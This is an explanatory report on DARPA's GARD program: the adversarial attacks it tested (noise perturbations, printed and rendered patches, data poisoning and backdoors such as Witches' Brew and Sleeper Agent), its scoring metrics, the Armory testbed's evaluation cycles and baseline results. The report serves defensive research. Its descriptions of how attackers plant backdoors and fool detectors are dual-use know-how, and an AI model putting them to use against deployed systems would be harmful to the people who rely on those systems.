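# DARPA GARD's evaluations of defenses against adversarial attacks, and what they showed

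## What GARD set out to test and how it scored a defense

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. From about 2020 to 2024, DARPA paid outside teams, which it calls performers, to build defenses for machine-learning systems against deliberate attempts to fool them. Most of the teams were at universities. Roughly twice a year, evaluators ran the performers' defenses through fixed tests on a shared software testbed named Armory. The design of those tests and the two ratios DARPA planned to use for scoring come from its solicitation for bids, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019).

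### The attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In the Open Source Initiative's podcast episode *How to secure AI systems*, Bruce Draper, who took over as GARD's program manager shortly before work began, gave the standard example of a panda picture that a model mistakes for a gibbon after a little noise is added. To find such noise, an attacker who can see inside the model calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, makes the change, and repeats. The attacker limits the total change so that people won't notice it. Some attackers compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on nearly any image and can be prepared in advance.

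A patch attack alters only one region of a scene, but as heavily as the attacker likes. The attacker can print the patch and stick it on a real object. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the program's launch statement, gives the example of a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit, though a human driver would have had no trouble with it.

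Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Armory's *Scenarios*, the testbed's catalogue of tests, includes one where the attacker adds a small mark to 1 to 30% of the training images of one kind of traffic sign and labels the marked images as another kind. The trained model then misreads signs of the first kind whenever they carry the mark. This is called a backdoor. Without the mark, the model behaves normally, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything.

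How dangerous an attacker is depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network and all its weights, and can calculate the panda noise directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and watch the outputs, for example by sending in variants of one image until the label flips. A blind or transfer attacker cannot query the network at all, so computes the attack on another model and hopes it carries over. DARPA's solicitation separated black-box from blind attacks, but Armory's catalogue also uses "black-box" for attacks computed on a substitute model. In its speaker-recognition test, for example, a model that works on spectrograms stands in for one that works on raw sound. Armory also uses the term "grey-box" for an attacker who computes the attack on the right model but without its defense, a case that matters a good deal for the scores below.

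An adaptive attacker also knows the defense and redesigns the attack to beat it. For example, if a defense tries to remove adversarial noise by compressing every image as a JPEG before classifying it, the attacker looks for noise that survives compression. This is a much harder test, and researchers often run it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defenses from leading conferences, although the researchers who proposed those defenses had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

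### Why DARPA wanted different tests

In 2019, according to DARPA's launch statement, existing defenses protected against specific attacks chosen in advance but remained vulnerable to others. DARPA complained in the solicitation that evaluations relied on "simplistic measures that are less relevant to security." Most research was on classifying still images, often from datasets too simple for the results to reveal much about large systems. Researchers usually altered the digital file, which did not test physical attacks such as a sticker on a real sign, and they often assumed the attacker had unlimited computing power.

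Researchers outside the program had similar complaints. Many defenses had seemed effective until someone attacked them properly. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), most defenses had been tested against only a small set of attacks, under limited assumptions about the attacker, which made real progress hard to identify.

DARPA saw promise in adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The method works against any attack that stays within the size limit used in training, whatever algorithm produced it. But it is slow, and it protects only against changes that are small by the chosen measure. A sticker can exceed the limit because it changes a few pixels by a large amount.

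DARPA tested defenses in scenarios that each specified the task, the data, a baseline model, the attacker's capabilities and the metrics, so that every result applied to a stated threat. It also barred research aimed only at stopping one specific attack.

### The plan

The solicitation called for 48 months of work in three phases, the first lasting 12 months and the other two 18 months each. Some contractors would develop theory and defenses, and another would build the testbed. No organization could do both, because DARPA wanted to avoid conflicts of interest and get objective results. A third party, the Government Evaluator, would devise the scenarios and conduct the evaluations on the testbed. DARPA did not invite bids for that role.

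Performers would face two evaluations a year. Each phase would have a main evaluation toward its end, with less formal ones in between. Performers would have ample notice of the scenarios. At least one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world, while the rest could be digital or simulated.

The phases were to get harder in several ways at once:

| Phase | Inputs | What the attacker gains | What else changes |
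|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One sensor: still images, single-source sound or single-camera video | Attacks on the finished model, or poisoning | Large datasets, on the scale of the photo collection ImageNet or bigger |
| 2 | Several sensors of one kind, such as multiple cameras | Black-box attacks, combined attacks, backdoors, more resources | Prediction tasks; fewer missed attacks allowed |
| 3 | Mixed modalities, such as video with sound | White-box attacks, still more resources | Defenses that adapt or interact during use |

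Every team building defenses had to handle still images plus sound or video. In Phase 1, a team could choose to address poisoning, attacks on the finished model, or both.

White-box attacks come last, which is odd because academic researchers commonly start with them. In practice, the evaluators planned for them much sooner. The satellite-image and speaker-recognition tests dated June 2020 in Armory already provide for white-box and adaptive attacks.

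A more lasting restriction was that GARD would use only published attacks, and performers could not develop new ones as part of their research. The testbed contractor was to add attacks as they appeared in the literature and adapt them to the scenarios, so a known method could still be retuned against a new defense. Still, a good result under this rule is evidence about already published methods, while a real adversary could also use new ones.

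### Who did what

When DARPA released GARD's tools to the public in December 2021, it credited five organizations: Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. Two Six, a defense technology company, built Armory, and the same developers maintain its successor, according to Two Six Technologies' *armory library*. IBM started the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which supplies many of Armory's attacks, before GARD began. GARD "made it better," Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

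MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, supplied datasets and scenarios, according to DARPA (2021). The solicitation assigned the job of devising scenarios to the Government Evaluator, so MITRE probably held that role or a large part of it, but neither DARPA's release nor Draper calls MITRE the Government Evaluator.

Google's documented contribution is a set of tutorials and a self-study repository of "test dummies," defenses with known faults that people could practice finding. In the Open Source Initiative interview, Draper named IBM, MITRE and Two Six as the companies doing most of the testing and evaluation work, and mentioned Google only for the tutorials. This is evidence against Google having run the tests, though its researchers may still have advised on attacks informally. DARPA's program page, *GARD*, lists the University of Chicago among the five creators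 of the public tools but does not attribute any particular tool to it.

The defense builders were a larger, mostly academic group. Draper said the whole program had about 15 partners. One team, from Intel Labs and Georgia Tech, published the code for the defenses it submitted.

### The two scores

Both of GARD's main scores come from four measurements of accuracy on the same task:

- N: no attack and no defense.
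- P: an attack and no defense.
- M: an attack, with the new defense in place.
- B: an attack, with a known baseline defense in place.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

A DFOM of 1 means that accuracy under attack is as high as it was without an attack. A score of 0 means the defense did not help, and a negative score means it made things worse.

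The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the accuracy that the new defense restores with what the baseline restores:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Anything above 1 beats the baseline. DARPA preferred the DIBD for comparisons between scenarios, reasoning that a consistent baseline would account for some scenarios being harder to defend than others. It set these targets, all of which a defense had to exceed:

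| Phase | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

DARPA knew that scores would vary with the sample of inputs, so it asked for histograms as well as single numbers. It also required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of values from random samples. Read literally, this lets a defense pass even if only the best tenth of its samples reach the target. DARPA may well have meant that nine samples in ten should reach it.

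Besides the two ratios, evaluators were to consider the amount of computation and energy used, the number of queries or poisoned samples an attack needed, and the kinds of error a defense made. Armory's *Measurement Overview* explains that for targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, Armory computes each metric twice, once to measure how often the model is right and once to measure how often the attacker gets the intended answer.

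In one of Armory's own tests, for example, a model sorts satellite and aerial images into 45 types of scene. Armory's baseline model is right 93% of the time with no attack (N), and a universal perturbation cuts that to 6% (P). If the system first compresses each image as a JPEG, accuracy under attack rises to 40%. With compression as the new defense, the DFOM is (40 − 6) / (93 − 6), or 0.39.

So ordinary image compression, which was not designed for security, clears the Phase 1 DFOM target of 0.3. But this was a grey-box test, in which the evaluators computed the perturbation on the undefended model and then applied it to the model with compression. An attacker who planned for the compression might well have pushed accuracy back down. The DFOM formula does not specify whether the attacker used to measure M knows about the defense, so a defense that has never faced an adaptive attack can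 have the same DFOM as one that has survived one.

If compression is the baseline, B is 40%, which means the baseline restores 34 points of accuracy. A new defense that restores all 87 lost points has a DIBD of 87 / 34, or about 2.6, the highest score possible without exceeding the model's clean accuracy. The Phase 1 target of 1.3 requires about 50% accuracy under attack and the Phase 2 target of 2 requires 74%, both of which are possible in principle. The Phase 3 target of 3 would require 108%, which is impossible.

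The DIBD equals the new defense's DFOM divided by the baseline's, so a decent baseline limits how high it can go. For sound and video, the Phase 3 target of 100 can be reached only if the baseline restores less than a hundredth of the lost accuracy. DARPA must have expected the baselines there to be close to useless, which was perhaps reasonable in 2019, when little work on defending audio and video existed.

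DARPA's solicitation used "the Madry defense" as its example of a baseline. This form of adversarial training, named after the researcher Aleksander Mądry, is far harder to beat than compression. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024), all defenses that rested on experiment had eventually been broken except those based on adversarial training. A DIBD is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline and the attack, because beating adversarial training by 30% under an adaptive attack would be notable, while beating JPEG compression by the same margin under a grey-box attack could mean very little.

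Sometimes the DIBD has no useful value. In the same satellite-image test, a universal patch lowers accuracy to 23%, and adding compression lowers it to 21%. Because B is now below P, a defense that restored every lost point would have a DIBD of −35. In Armory's test on combined radar and optical images, a patch on either kind of image lowers accuracy to zero, with or without compression. Calculating the DIBD would then require dividing by zero, so only the DFOM is usable.

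## The evaluation cycles in order, and what DARPA said about their outcomes

DARPA does not seem to have published a calendar of GARD's evaluations, so the one below is a reconstruction. Most of it comes from the Armory release notes by Two Six's developers, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, and from the version dates in the same open-source software catalogue. The developers mentioned Evals 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 by number but never Evals 2 or 4, so the contents of those two have to be inferred from the dates.

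| Cycle | Relevant Armory versions | What was new | Evidence for the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eval 1 | April to September 2020 | Satellite-image classification, speaker identification, video action recognition, poisoned traffic signs | Named in the notes |
| Eval 2 | October and November 2020 | Overhead object detection, printed patches (APRICOT), radar-plus-optical images, speech recognition | Inferred |
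| Eval 3 | March to July 2021 | Fresh patches rendered into photographs (DAPRICOT) | Named |
| Eval 4 | October to December 2021 | Simulated driving scenes (CARLA) | Inferred |
| Eval 5 | May to July 2022 | Attacks on depth data, poisoning without a trigger | Named |
| Eval 6 | October 2022 to February 2023 | Tracking of several people at once, hidden-trigger poisoning, poisoned audio | Named |
| Eval 7 | May to August 2023 | Poisoned object detectors | Named |
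| Eval 8 | October and November 2023 | No new test data | Named, but no record that it took place |

The dates show when the software was ready. The evaluators probably ran the tests in the following weeks.

The Eval 2 row is the least certain. In September 2020 the developers updated the traffic-sign test for "Eval 1 Round 1," which implies at least one more round, and the tests they added that October could have belonged to that round rather than to Eval 2. A copy of the code on uithub shows that they kept the settings for Evals 1 to 4 in a single folder, so the folder doesn't show which evaluation the October tests belonged to.

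Placing CARLA in Eval 4 is safer, although the Eval 4 folder contains no CARLA settings. Two Six released the first CARLA test data in December 2021, about five months after the Eval 3 settings and five months before the first Eval 5 version. In May 2022, the developers replaced the CARLA data because its annotations were faulty, and sorted Armory's settings by cycle. They probably filed the revised CARLA tests under Eval 5 and deleted the old ones.

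### From satellite images to printed patches

The first four tests were in Armory by May 2020. For satellite images and speaker identification, the attacker used a universal perturbation. According to Armory's catalogue, the evaluators chose this to mimic a physical attack, which an attacker also has to prepare in advance. On satellite images, the attacker could also use a patch covering up to a quarter of the picture. In the video test, the evaluators assumed the attacker had made the video and so could tailor the attack to each clip.

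In October 2020 the developers added object detectors, which have to find objects in a scene as well as name them. In one test, the attacker used a patch smaller than 100 by 100 pixels to try to hide objects in satellite images a few hundred pixels wide. In another, a model had to classify areas by local climate from a radar image and an optical image of the same place. The attacker could alter only one of the two images, so a defense might have succeeded by relying on the other. In the speech-recognition test, the attacker tried either to garble the transcript or to make the system write a chosen phrase.

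A subtler poisoning attack on traffic signs followed a month later. In the original version, the attacker mislabels the images that contain the trigger, so a person reviewing the training data could spot them. The "clean-label" version keeps every label correct. The attacker makes imperceptible changes to images of the target sign and adds the trigger, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that sign. When the trigger later appears on a different sign, the model misclassifies it as the target sign.

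The other October addition, APRICOT, is a set of more than 1,000 photographs of real scenes containing printed patches. Each patch is meant to make a detector report one of ten kinds of object at the patch's location. The patches were computed against three detectors, and Armory's catalogue strongly recommended that performers build on one of them to keep the test as close to white-box as possible. Because the printed patches were fixed, the test still couldn't include patches redesigned to beat a team's defense.

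DAPRICOT, short for Dynamic APRICOT, solved that problem by using photographs of green screens instead of patches. It has 15 scenes, each with screens of three shapes, photographed from three distances, heights and angles. The data includes measurements of the natural light. An evaluator can compute a new patch against a submitted defense, fit it to the screen's outline and adjust its colors to the lighting, so that it looks roughly as it would if printed. MITRE's later datasets for GARD often used this method.

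DAPRICOT's drawback is that nobody prints the patches, so it may not show when glare or a printer's limited colors would spoil one in real life. Armory's catalogue calls these attacks "physical-like." DARPA (2021) credited APRICOT with letting users project things in 3D, but this sounds more like DAPRICOT, since APRICOT's patches are already in the photographs.

The July 2021 settings for Eval 3 also allowed patches at random positions. In speech recognition, the evaluators could now require an attack to work over a channel with echoes, which is closer to playing a sound in a room, as well as over a perfect channel.

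### Simulated streets and harder poisoning

In the first tests using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a detector had to find vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in street scenes, and a tracker had to follow a pedestrian through a video. Both tests, like DAPRICOT, used green screens with lighting data. In the videos, the attacker had to use the same patch in every frame, as with a real poster.

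Some of the detectors used depth data (the distance to each point) as well as color. At first the attacker could change only the colors, so a defense could rely on the unaltered depth data. In Eval 5 the attacker could change both. It isn't clear how a real attacker would do this, since a flat sticker barely changes the distance to a surface. They might need a specially shaped object or a way to interfere with the sensor.

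Eval 5 also added a better patch attack. It could calculate gradients through the step that fits the patch into the scene, which the older method could not do. This let the attacker work out how changing any part of the patch would affect the detector after perspective and lighting had altered the patch. The new attack was also much faster, which matters when evaluators have to attack many defenses.

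For speech recognition, Eval 5 introduced attacks meant to reverse the meaning of a sentence while changing few words, as adding "not" to an order would. Such an attack would look minor by the usual measure, the share of words that are wrong, so the developers added a measure of whether the new transcript contradicts the original.

Poisoning became harder to detect over the next two cycles. Eval 5 included Witches' Brew, an attack that needs no trigger. The attacker picks a few test images in advance, then makes small changes to training images so that training on them pushes the model's weights in the same direction as training on the test images with wrong labels. Eval 6 added Sleeper Agent, which uses a similar method to plant a backdoor. The trigger appears only in the images the attacker later wants misread, so searching the training data for a suspicious mark would not find it. Eval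 6 also had a backdoor test on spoken commands, and Armory's files include a car horn, clapping, a whistle and a dog-training clicker as triggers.

From Eval 5 on, Armory also measured how poisoning defenses affected unpoisoned data. Many of these defenses filter out training examples that look unusual. A filter can score well against poison but also remove unusual genuine examples, leaving the model worse at recognizing them. The developers added measures of this bias for both the filter and the trained model.

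Eval 6 extended the tracking task from one pedestrian to several. A tracker could now fail by losing people or by confusing one with another, and Armory scored these errors both separately and together. Eval 6 also added a new set of simulated scenes viewed from above, again with color and depth.

Eval 7 reused the tracking and overhead tests with updated attacks and added tests of poisoned object detectors. The attacker could plant any of four backdoors, with a trigger meant to make the detector mislabel one object, mislabel every object in the image, miss an object, or report one that wasn't there. Earlier backdoor tests had covered only classifiers, which give a whole image or sound clip one label.

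The evidence that Eval 8 took place is weak. Two Six titled its October 30, 2023 release "Armory v0.19.0 for Eval 8." The release had a more general patch attack and an update to detector poisoning, but no new dataset, and the code on uithub has no Eval 8 folder. Two small bug fixes followed within about two weeks, the second only for poisoning tests and for evaluations that hit a particular error. Someone was probably still using the software, perhaps to rerun Eval 7's scenarios on improved defenses, but I would not treat that as confirmation of Eval 8.

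### One cycle, step by step

Eval 6 is the best documented of the cycles. It started on October 11, 2022 with version 0.16.0, which gave performers development data for the new tests. For multi-object tracking, they got practice videos, a trained baseline model, patch attacks and example settings. According to Ecosyste.ms, one developer contributed all four from a MITRE email address, which supports the view that MITRE filled a large part of the evaluator's role.

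The performers then built their defenses. In the earlier scenarios, they could use the baseline model or replace it with their own if the defense needed a different design. They could also run Armory's published attacks, so they knew the general type of attack they would face.

A team then had to package its defense so that Armory could load it. Intel Labs and Georgia Tech's published code, *Object Sensing and Cognition for Adversarial Robustness*, has a command that builds the team's GARD submission, which runs in Armory. Because teams shared one system, evaluators could apply the same attack to several defenses without rewriting it.

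On January 6, 2023, almost three months after the development data, Two Six released the test data, which consisted of new tracking videos, overhead scenes and audio triggers. The delay makes it likely that the evaluators held this data back until the teams had finished, but there is no public deadline to check this against. For DAPRICOT and the earlier CARLA tests, the gap was also two to three months.

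According to the early catalogue, performers should expect black-box attacks to use a surrogate model or dataset they had not seen. For adaptive attacks, Armory let evaluators replace parts of a defended model while computing the attack. This helps when a defense includes a step, such as image compression, that blocks the gradients an attacker needs. The evaluator substitutes a smoother imitation of that step, computes the attack, and tries it on the real defense.

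It is unknown how thoroughly the evaluators did this. The CARLA entries in the January 2022 catalogue include a promise of adaptive attacks for performers. The later entries for CARLA, multi-object tracking and Sleeper Agent do not. But Two Six had also cut most references to performers by then, so it may have left the promise out simply because it was rewriting the catalogue for outsiders.

The evaluators seem to have been at work for some time by February 13, 2023, when Two Six released a fix it described as "only of interest to sleeper agent evaluators." Armory saved the scores from each run to a file, but there is no public account of how the evaluators reported them to the teams, or whether a team could revise and retry a failed defense before the next cycle.

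### How the sequence compared with the plan

The eight numbered cycles match the schedule in DARPA's solicitation. If the phases kept to their planned lengths, Evals 1 and 2 belonged to Phase 1, Evals 3 to 5 to Phase 2, and Evals 6 to 8 to Phase 3.

The contents followed the plan less closely. DARPA (2019) had expected to begin with images and then move on to video, audio and systems with several sensors, but video and audio were included from the start, and the radar-plus-optical test arrived in the first year. The mixture of video and audio that DARPA gave as an example for Phase 3 never appeared in Armory, and neither did a test built around defenses that adapt during use. There was also no prediction task, unless tracking counts.

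The bigger departure concerns physical-world scenarios, of which DARPA had wanted at least one per phase. APRICOT fits this requirement reasonably well because people printed the patches and photographed them in real places. DAPRICOT has real photographs but digital patches, and everything in CARLA is digital. If the phase dates above are right, Phase 3 had no physical test in Armory. The evaluators may have run one elsewhere, but I have found no sign of it.

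GARD had good reason to move away from printed patches, because testing an adaptive attack physically would mean printing a new patch for every defense, putting it up and photographing it again from many angles. Rendering let the evaluators give the attacker more knowledge, which was probably the more urgent need because so many published defenses had failed against adaptive attacks. But it left GARD with less evidence on whether the attacks or the defenses would work outside a computer.

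### What officials said

Bruce Draper gave his most detailed public assessment in the Open Source Initiative interview, apparently recorded in 2023. He did not think anyone could produce "one defense that will be perfect forever," and compared the problem to conventional cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. He wanted developers to use common tools so that when someone found a better defense, everyone could adopt it quickly.

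Draper also said that practice was ahead of theory. Cryptographers can relate the length of a key to the protection it gives, but researchers had no equivalent for attacks on AI. He acknowledged that robustness usually comes with some loss of accuracy, and hoped that Armory would let people measure the trade-off. He didn't give any results from the evaluations.

Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, was more upbeat in March 2024. He said that GARD "has built state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise added to data, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. He did not name a defense or give a score. His claim could well be true, but a state-of-the-art defense is one that is better than the alternatives, and in a field where most defenses fail, it may not be good enough to rely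 on.

Turek also said that DARPA's teams had developed some of the algorithms with researchers at Google, though he did not say which ones. That is a larger role than the tutorials Draper credited to the company.

The passages DefenseScoop quotes from budget documents cover GARD's aims, funding and planned handover, but not its findings. They restate DARPA's 2019 criticisms of existing defenses. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, because the program was ending.

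No scores by team or by phase appear to be public, and neither does a final technical report, so outsiders can't tell whether any defense met DARPA's targets for DFOM and DIBD, or whether defenses improved from one cycle to the next. DARPA may have good reasons to keep some results private, since a list of failed defenses could help attackers. That concern seems weaker for summary scores, because the program's defenses and attacks were largely open source.

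### What happened to the tools

Turek said DARPA had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the department set up in 2022 to speed its adoption of AI. The office could adapt them for military use and share them across the department. He didn't say whether any military system was already using a GARD defense.

Draper expected IBM to continue work on ART and Two Six on Armory after DARPA's funding ended. Two Six had by then begun to separate the public tool from the research program. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, the company renamed the original version GARD-Armory, reserved it for GARD performers, and directed everyone else to armory-library, a new, more flexible version. A US Army contract also supported the new version, according to Two Six Technologies.

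Draper had hoped for an active international community that could carry on without DARPA. The signs are not encouraging for Armory, Two Six Technologies' library. As of October 2025, its newest listed version dated from June 2024, around the end of GARD.

DARPA returned to the problem in 2025 with a program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). In its announcement, DARPA acknowledged that attacks on AI had mostly been shown in laboratory conditions. SABER is meant to build a team that attacks AI-enabled military systems in realistic operational settings to find out how vulnerable they are.

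## What the evaluators' own baseline tests measured

Armory's documentation includes results for many of GARD's scenarios, all from baseline models with simple, well-known defenses. It has no results for the performers' defenses, which had to beat these baselines.

Outside the poisoning tests, the baseline defense was always compression. JPEG divides an image into small blocks, describes each one as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the amount of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones. This removes faint detail, which should include much of the adversarial noise, since that noise is usually faint and fine-grained. Noise strong enough to survive the rounding still reaches the model, and so does most of a patch, because the attacker can make a patch as bold as they like. MP3 compression does something similar to sound by dropping what people are unlikely to hear.

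The satellite-image and APRICOT results are for attackers who did not take the compression into account. For most other tests, the documentation doesn't specify whether they did. A few results are missing because the attack and the compression software were incompatible, or because the compression step blocked the gradients. Neither problem would have affected attacks computed on the model without compression, so the evaluators probably attacked at least some models with the compression in place.

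### Video

In the video test, a model had to name the action in each of 100 clips. Without an attack it was right 92% of the time, with or without compression. Armory gives these results under attack:

| Attack | Strength | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame saliency | 0.4% change per pixel | 0% | 81% |
| Frame saliency | 0.8% | 0% | 47% |
| Frame saliency | 1.5% | 0% | 23% |
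| Flicker | Least visible | 51% | 44% |
| Flicker | Most visible | 37% | 38% |
| Patch | 10% of the frame | 2% | 1% |
| Patch | 20% of the frame | 0% | 0% |
| Border around the frame | 10% of the frame | 0% | 3% |
| Border around the frame | 20% of the frame | 0% | 0% |

The frame-saliency attack adds faint noise to a clip, prioritizing the frames that most affect the model's answer. Against the undefended model, the weakest version did as much damage as the strongest. Compression, used as a defense, undid most of the damage from the weakest noise but little from the strongest, which still changed each pixel by only about four brightness levels out of 256. As the noise increased, the DFOM fell from 0.88 to 0.51 to 0.25. The same defense would have met DARPA's Phase 2 target of 0.7 or missed the Phase 1 target of 0.3, depending only on how much noise the evaluators allowed.

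Compression made no clear difference to the flicker attack, which shifts the color of whole frames and so adds no fine detail for compression to remove. With 100 clips, an accuracy near 50% could easily be off by ten points either way, so the small differences in those rows mean little. The results show much more clearly that compression failed against patches and borders.

### Patches on still images

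Armory mostly scores object detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector locates and names objects. The baseline detector scored only 0.284 without an attack on a set of overhead images covering 62 kinds of object, according to Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation*. The evaluators then used masked PGD, which repeats the pixel-by-pixel calculation behind the panda example but changes only the pixels inside a patch. The largest patch, 100 by 100 pixels, cut mAP to 0.076, and compression raised it only to 0.092.

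Compression also lowered mAP on unattacked images by 0.052, to 0.232, which outweighed the 0.016 gain on attacked images. Against Robust DPatch, an attack designed to keep working when the patch moves or the lighting changes, compression made the detector slightly worse at every patch size.

The model that combined radar and optical images did even worse. It was right on 58% of 1,000 unattacked images, but a patch covering 5% of either image cut that to zero, with or without compression. The intact image didn't save any of the answers, even though the baseline model processes the two kinds of image separately and merges them only at the end.

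In DAPRICOT, the attacker tried to make a detector report a chosen object where the patch was. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* reports that Masked PGD succeeded in 99% of 100 images, with or without compression. Robust DPatch succeeded in 56% without compression and 61% with it. Small patches worked almost as well as large ones.

APRICOT's printed patches were much less effective than DAPRICOT's digital ones. The mAP for the objects the attacker wanted the detector to report was 0.057 in APRICOT, compared with 0.91 for masked PGD in DAPRICOT. Compression lowered the APRICOT figure to 0.046. Glare, distance and printing probably explain some of the gap between APRICOT and DAPRICOT, but these results can't show how much, because the evaluators could tailor DAPRICOT's patches to the detector under test, whereas many of APRICOT's had to transfer from other detectors.

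### Speech

For speech recognition, Armory mainly uses the word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* reports a baseline error rate of 10% on clean recordings and 13% after MP3 compression. Adding noise with a hundredth of the speech's power raised the rate to 46%, or 53% with compression. In a test on 1,000 recordings, the Kenansville attack, which removes weak parts of the sound, produced an error rate of 27%, or 36% with compression.

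MP3 compression raised the error rate in all six tests where the evaluators tried it against an attacker who only wanted to garble the transcript. MP3 is designed around human hearing, so it probably discards sounds that the speech recognizer needs.

Compression did better against some of the attacks meant to reverse a sentence's meaning and, as with video, helped most when the attack was faint. With the loudest noise, it lowered the share of transcripts that contradicted the original only from 98% to 96%. With noise a hundred times weaker, it lowered the share from 53% to 34%.

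### Driving scenes

The evaluators used driving scenes made in the CARLA simulator to test whether a second sensor could protect a detector where compression could not. One baseline detector used only color images, while another also used depth. The results below show mAP before and after each attack, all without compression. They come from Armory's early catalogue, its *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* and a later version of that page.

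| Test | Attack | Color-only detector | Color-and-depth detector | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First street scenes, medium patch | Robust DPatch, color only | 0.48 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.56 | 10 |
| Eval 5 street scenes | Robust DPatch, color and depth | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 20 |
| Eval 5 street scenes | Adversarial Patch, color and depth | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.90 → 0.50 | 20 |
| Eval 6 overhead scenes | Adversarial Patch, color and depth | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.58 → 0.19 | 15 |
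| Eval 7 overhead scenes, hallucination set | Adversarial Patch, color and depth | 0.74 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.20 | 25 |
| Eval 7 overhead scenes, disappearance set | Adversarial Patch, color and depth | 0.74 → 0.01 | 0.76 → 0.55 | 25 |

In the first tests, the color-and-depth detector lost almost none of its score, while the color-only detector lost half. Small and large patches gave similar results. But each patch size was tested on only 10 images, and the result mostly showed that a sensor the attacker can't affect is useful.

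In Eval 5, the attacker could also shift the depth readings by up to 3 meters. Robust DPatch now lowered the color-and-depth detector's score slightly more than the color-only detector's. Adversarial Patch, the attack added that cycle, cut the color-and-depth detector's score from 0.90 to 0.50. The detector still scored higher than the color-only one, but it had also scored higher before the attack, and both lost roughly half their scores.

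Depth helped more in the overhead scenes. Adversarial Patch cut the color-only detector's score to almost zero, while the color-and-depth detector kept between a quarter and three-quarters of its score. That was still less robust than in the first tests, which had shown near-immunity.

I doubt that tampering with depth explains the whole drop. Between the first tests and Eval 5, the developers also replaced the images and introduced the stronger attack, and the results come from different versions of Armory. The published results include no run of Adversarial Patch against the color-and-depth detector with the depth data left alone, which would have separated the effect of tampering with depth from the effects of the other changes. In the Eval 6 test, the listed limit on depth changes is only 3 centimeters. If that isn't a typo, it suggests that the attack worked mostly through color.

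Compression gave inconsistent results here. In Eval 5, the color-and-depth detector scored 0.89 with compression and 0.81 without it under Robust DPatch, and 0.57 with it and 0.50 without it under Adversarial Patch. But in Eval 7, scores under Adversarial Patch were lower with compression, falling from 0.20 to 0.05 on one set and from 0.55 to 0.45 on the other, according to Armory. With so few images, a handful of difficult scenes could account for much of this inconsistency.

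The evaluators have no JPEG compression results for Adversarial Patch against the color-only detector, because their version of the compression blocked the gradients that the attack needed. The most vulnerable detector therefore has no baseline under the strongest attack, and nobody can calculate a DIBD without one.

Armory also recorded the kinds of mistakes the detectors made. Under Adversarial Patch in Eval 5, the color-only detector went from reporting about 4 nonexistent objects per image to 43, and from missing 16% of real objects to 40%. In one Eval 7 test, the detector reported 100 false objects per image and no real ones, probably because it could report at most 100 objects and the false ones filled that limit. In a self-driving car, missing a pedestrian could be fatal, while a false object might make the car brake for no reason.

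Trackers were vulnerable too. In Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, a tracker followed one pedestrian through 20 videos. The attack cut the average overlap between the tracker's predicted box and the true one from 0.52 to 0.15, and compression raised it only to 0.17.

Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* reports tests of a tracker following several pedestrians at once. The Adversarial Patch attack lowered the tracker's combined score for detection and identity from 0.55 to 0.32 out of 1, mainly because the tracker failed to detect people. Another attack, Robust DPatch, lowered the score only to 0.48. Compression, used as a defense, lowered the score more than Robust DPatch did, to 0.42 with no attack and to 0.34 when the two were combined.

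### Poisoning

Compressing an input doesn't remove a backdoor that the model has already learned, so poisoning needs different defenses. Armory's *Poisoning* defines a backdoor attack's success rate as the share of test examples from the attacked class, with the trigger added, that the model gives the attacker's chosen label. Armory also measures accuracy on clean data, because a good backdoor leaves it high.

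Two of the testbed's five baseline defenses, activation clustering and spectral signatures, try to filter out poisoned examples before the final training. Both start by training a model on the suspect data and recording its activations, the values that the network computes internally for each example.

Suppose an attacker has marked some stop signs and labeled them as speed-limit signs. The model learns to recognize real speed-limit signs by their numbers and the poisoned ones by the mark, so the two kinds tend to produce different activations. Activation clustering splits the activations for each label into two groups and treats a suspiciously small group as poison. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations for a label vary most and removes the examples farthest out along it. Either filter could fail if the poisoned examples produce ordinary-looking activations, which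 seems more likely when the attacker has left their labels correct.

A third baseline, *DP-InstaHide*, blends training images together and adds random noise instead of trying to find the poison. This makes it harder for the model to learn from the attacker's careful changes.

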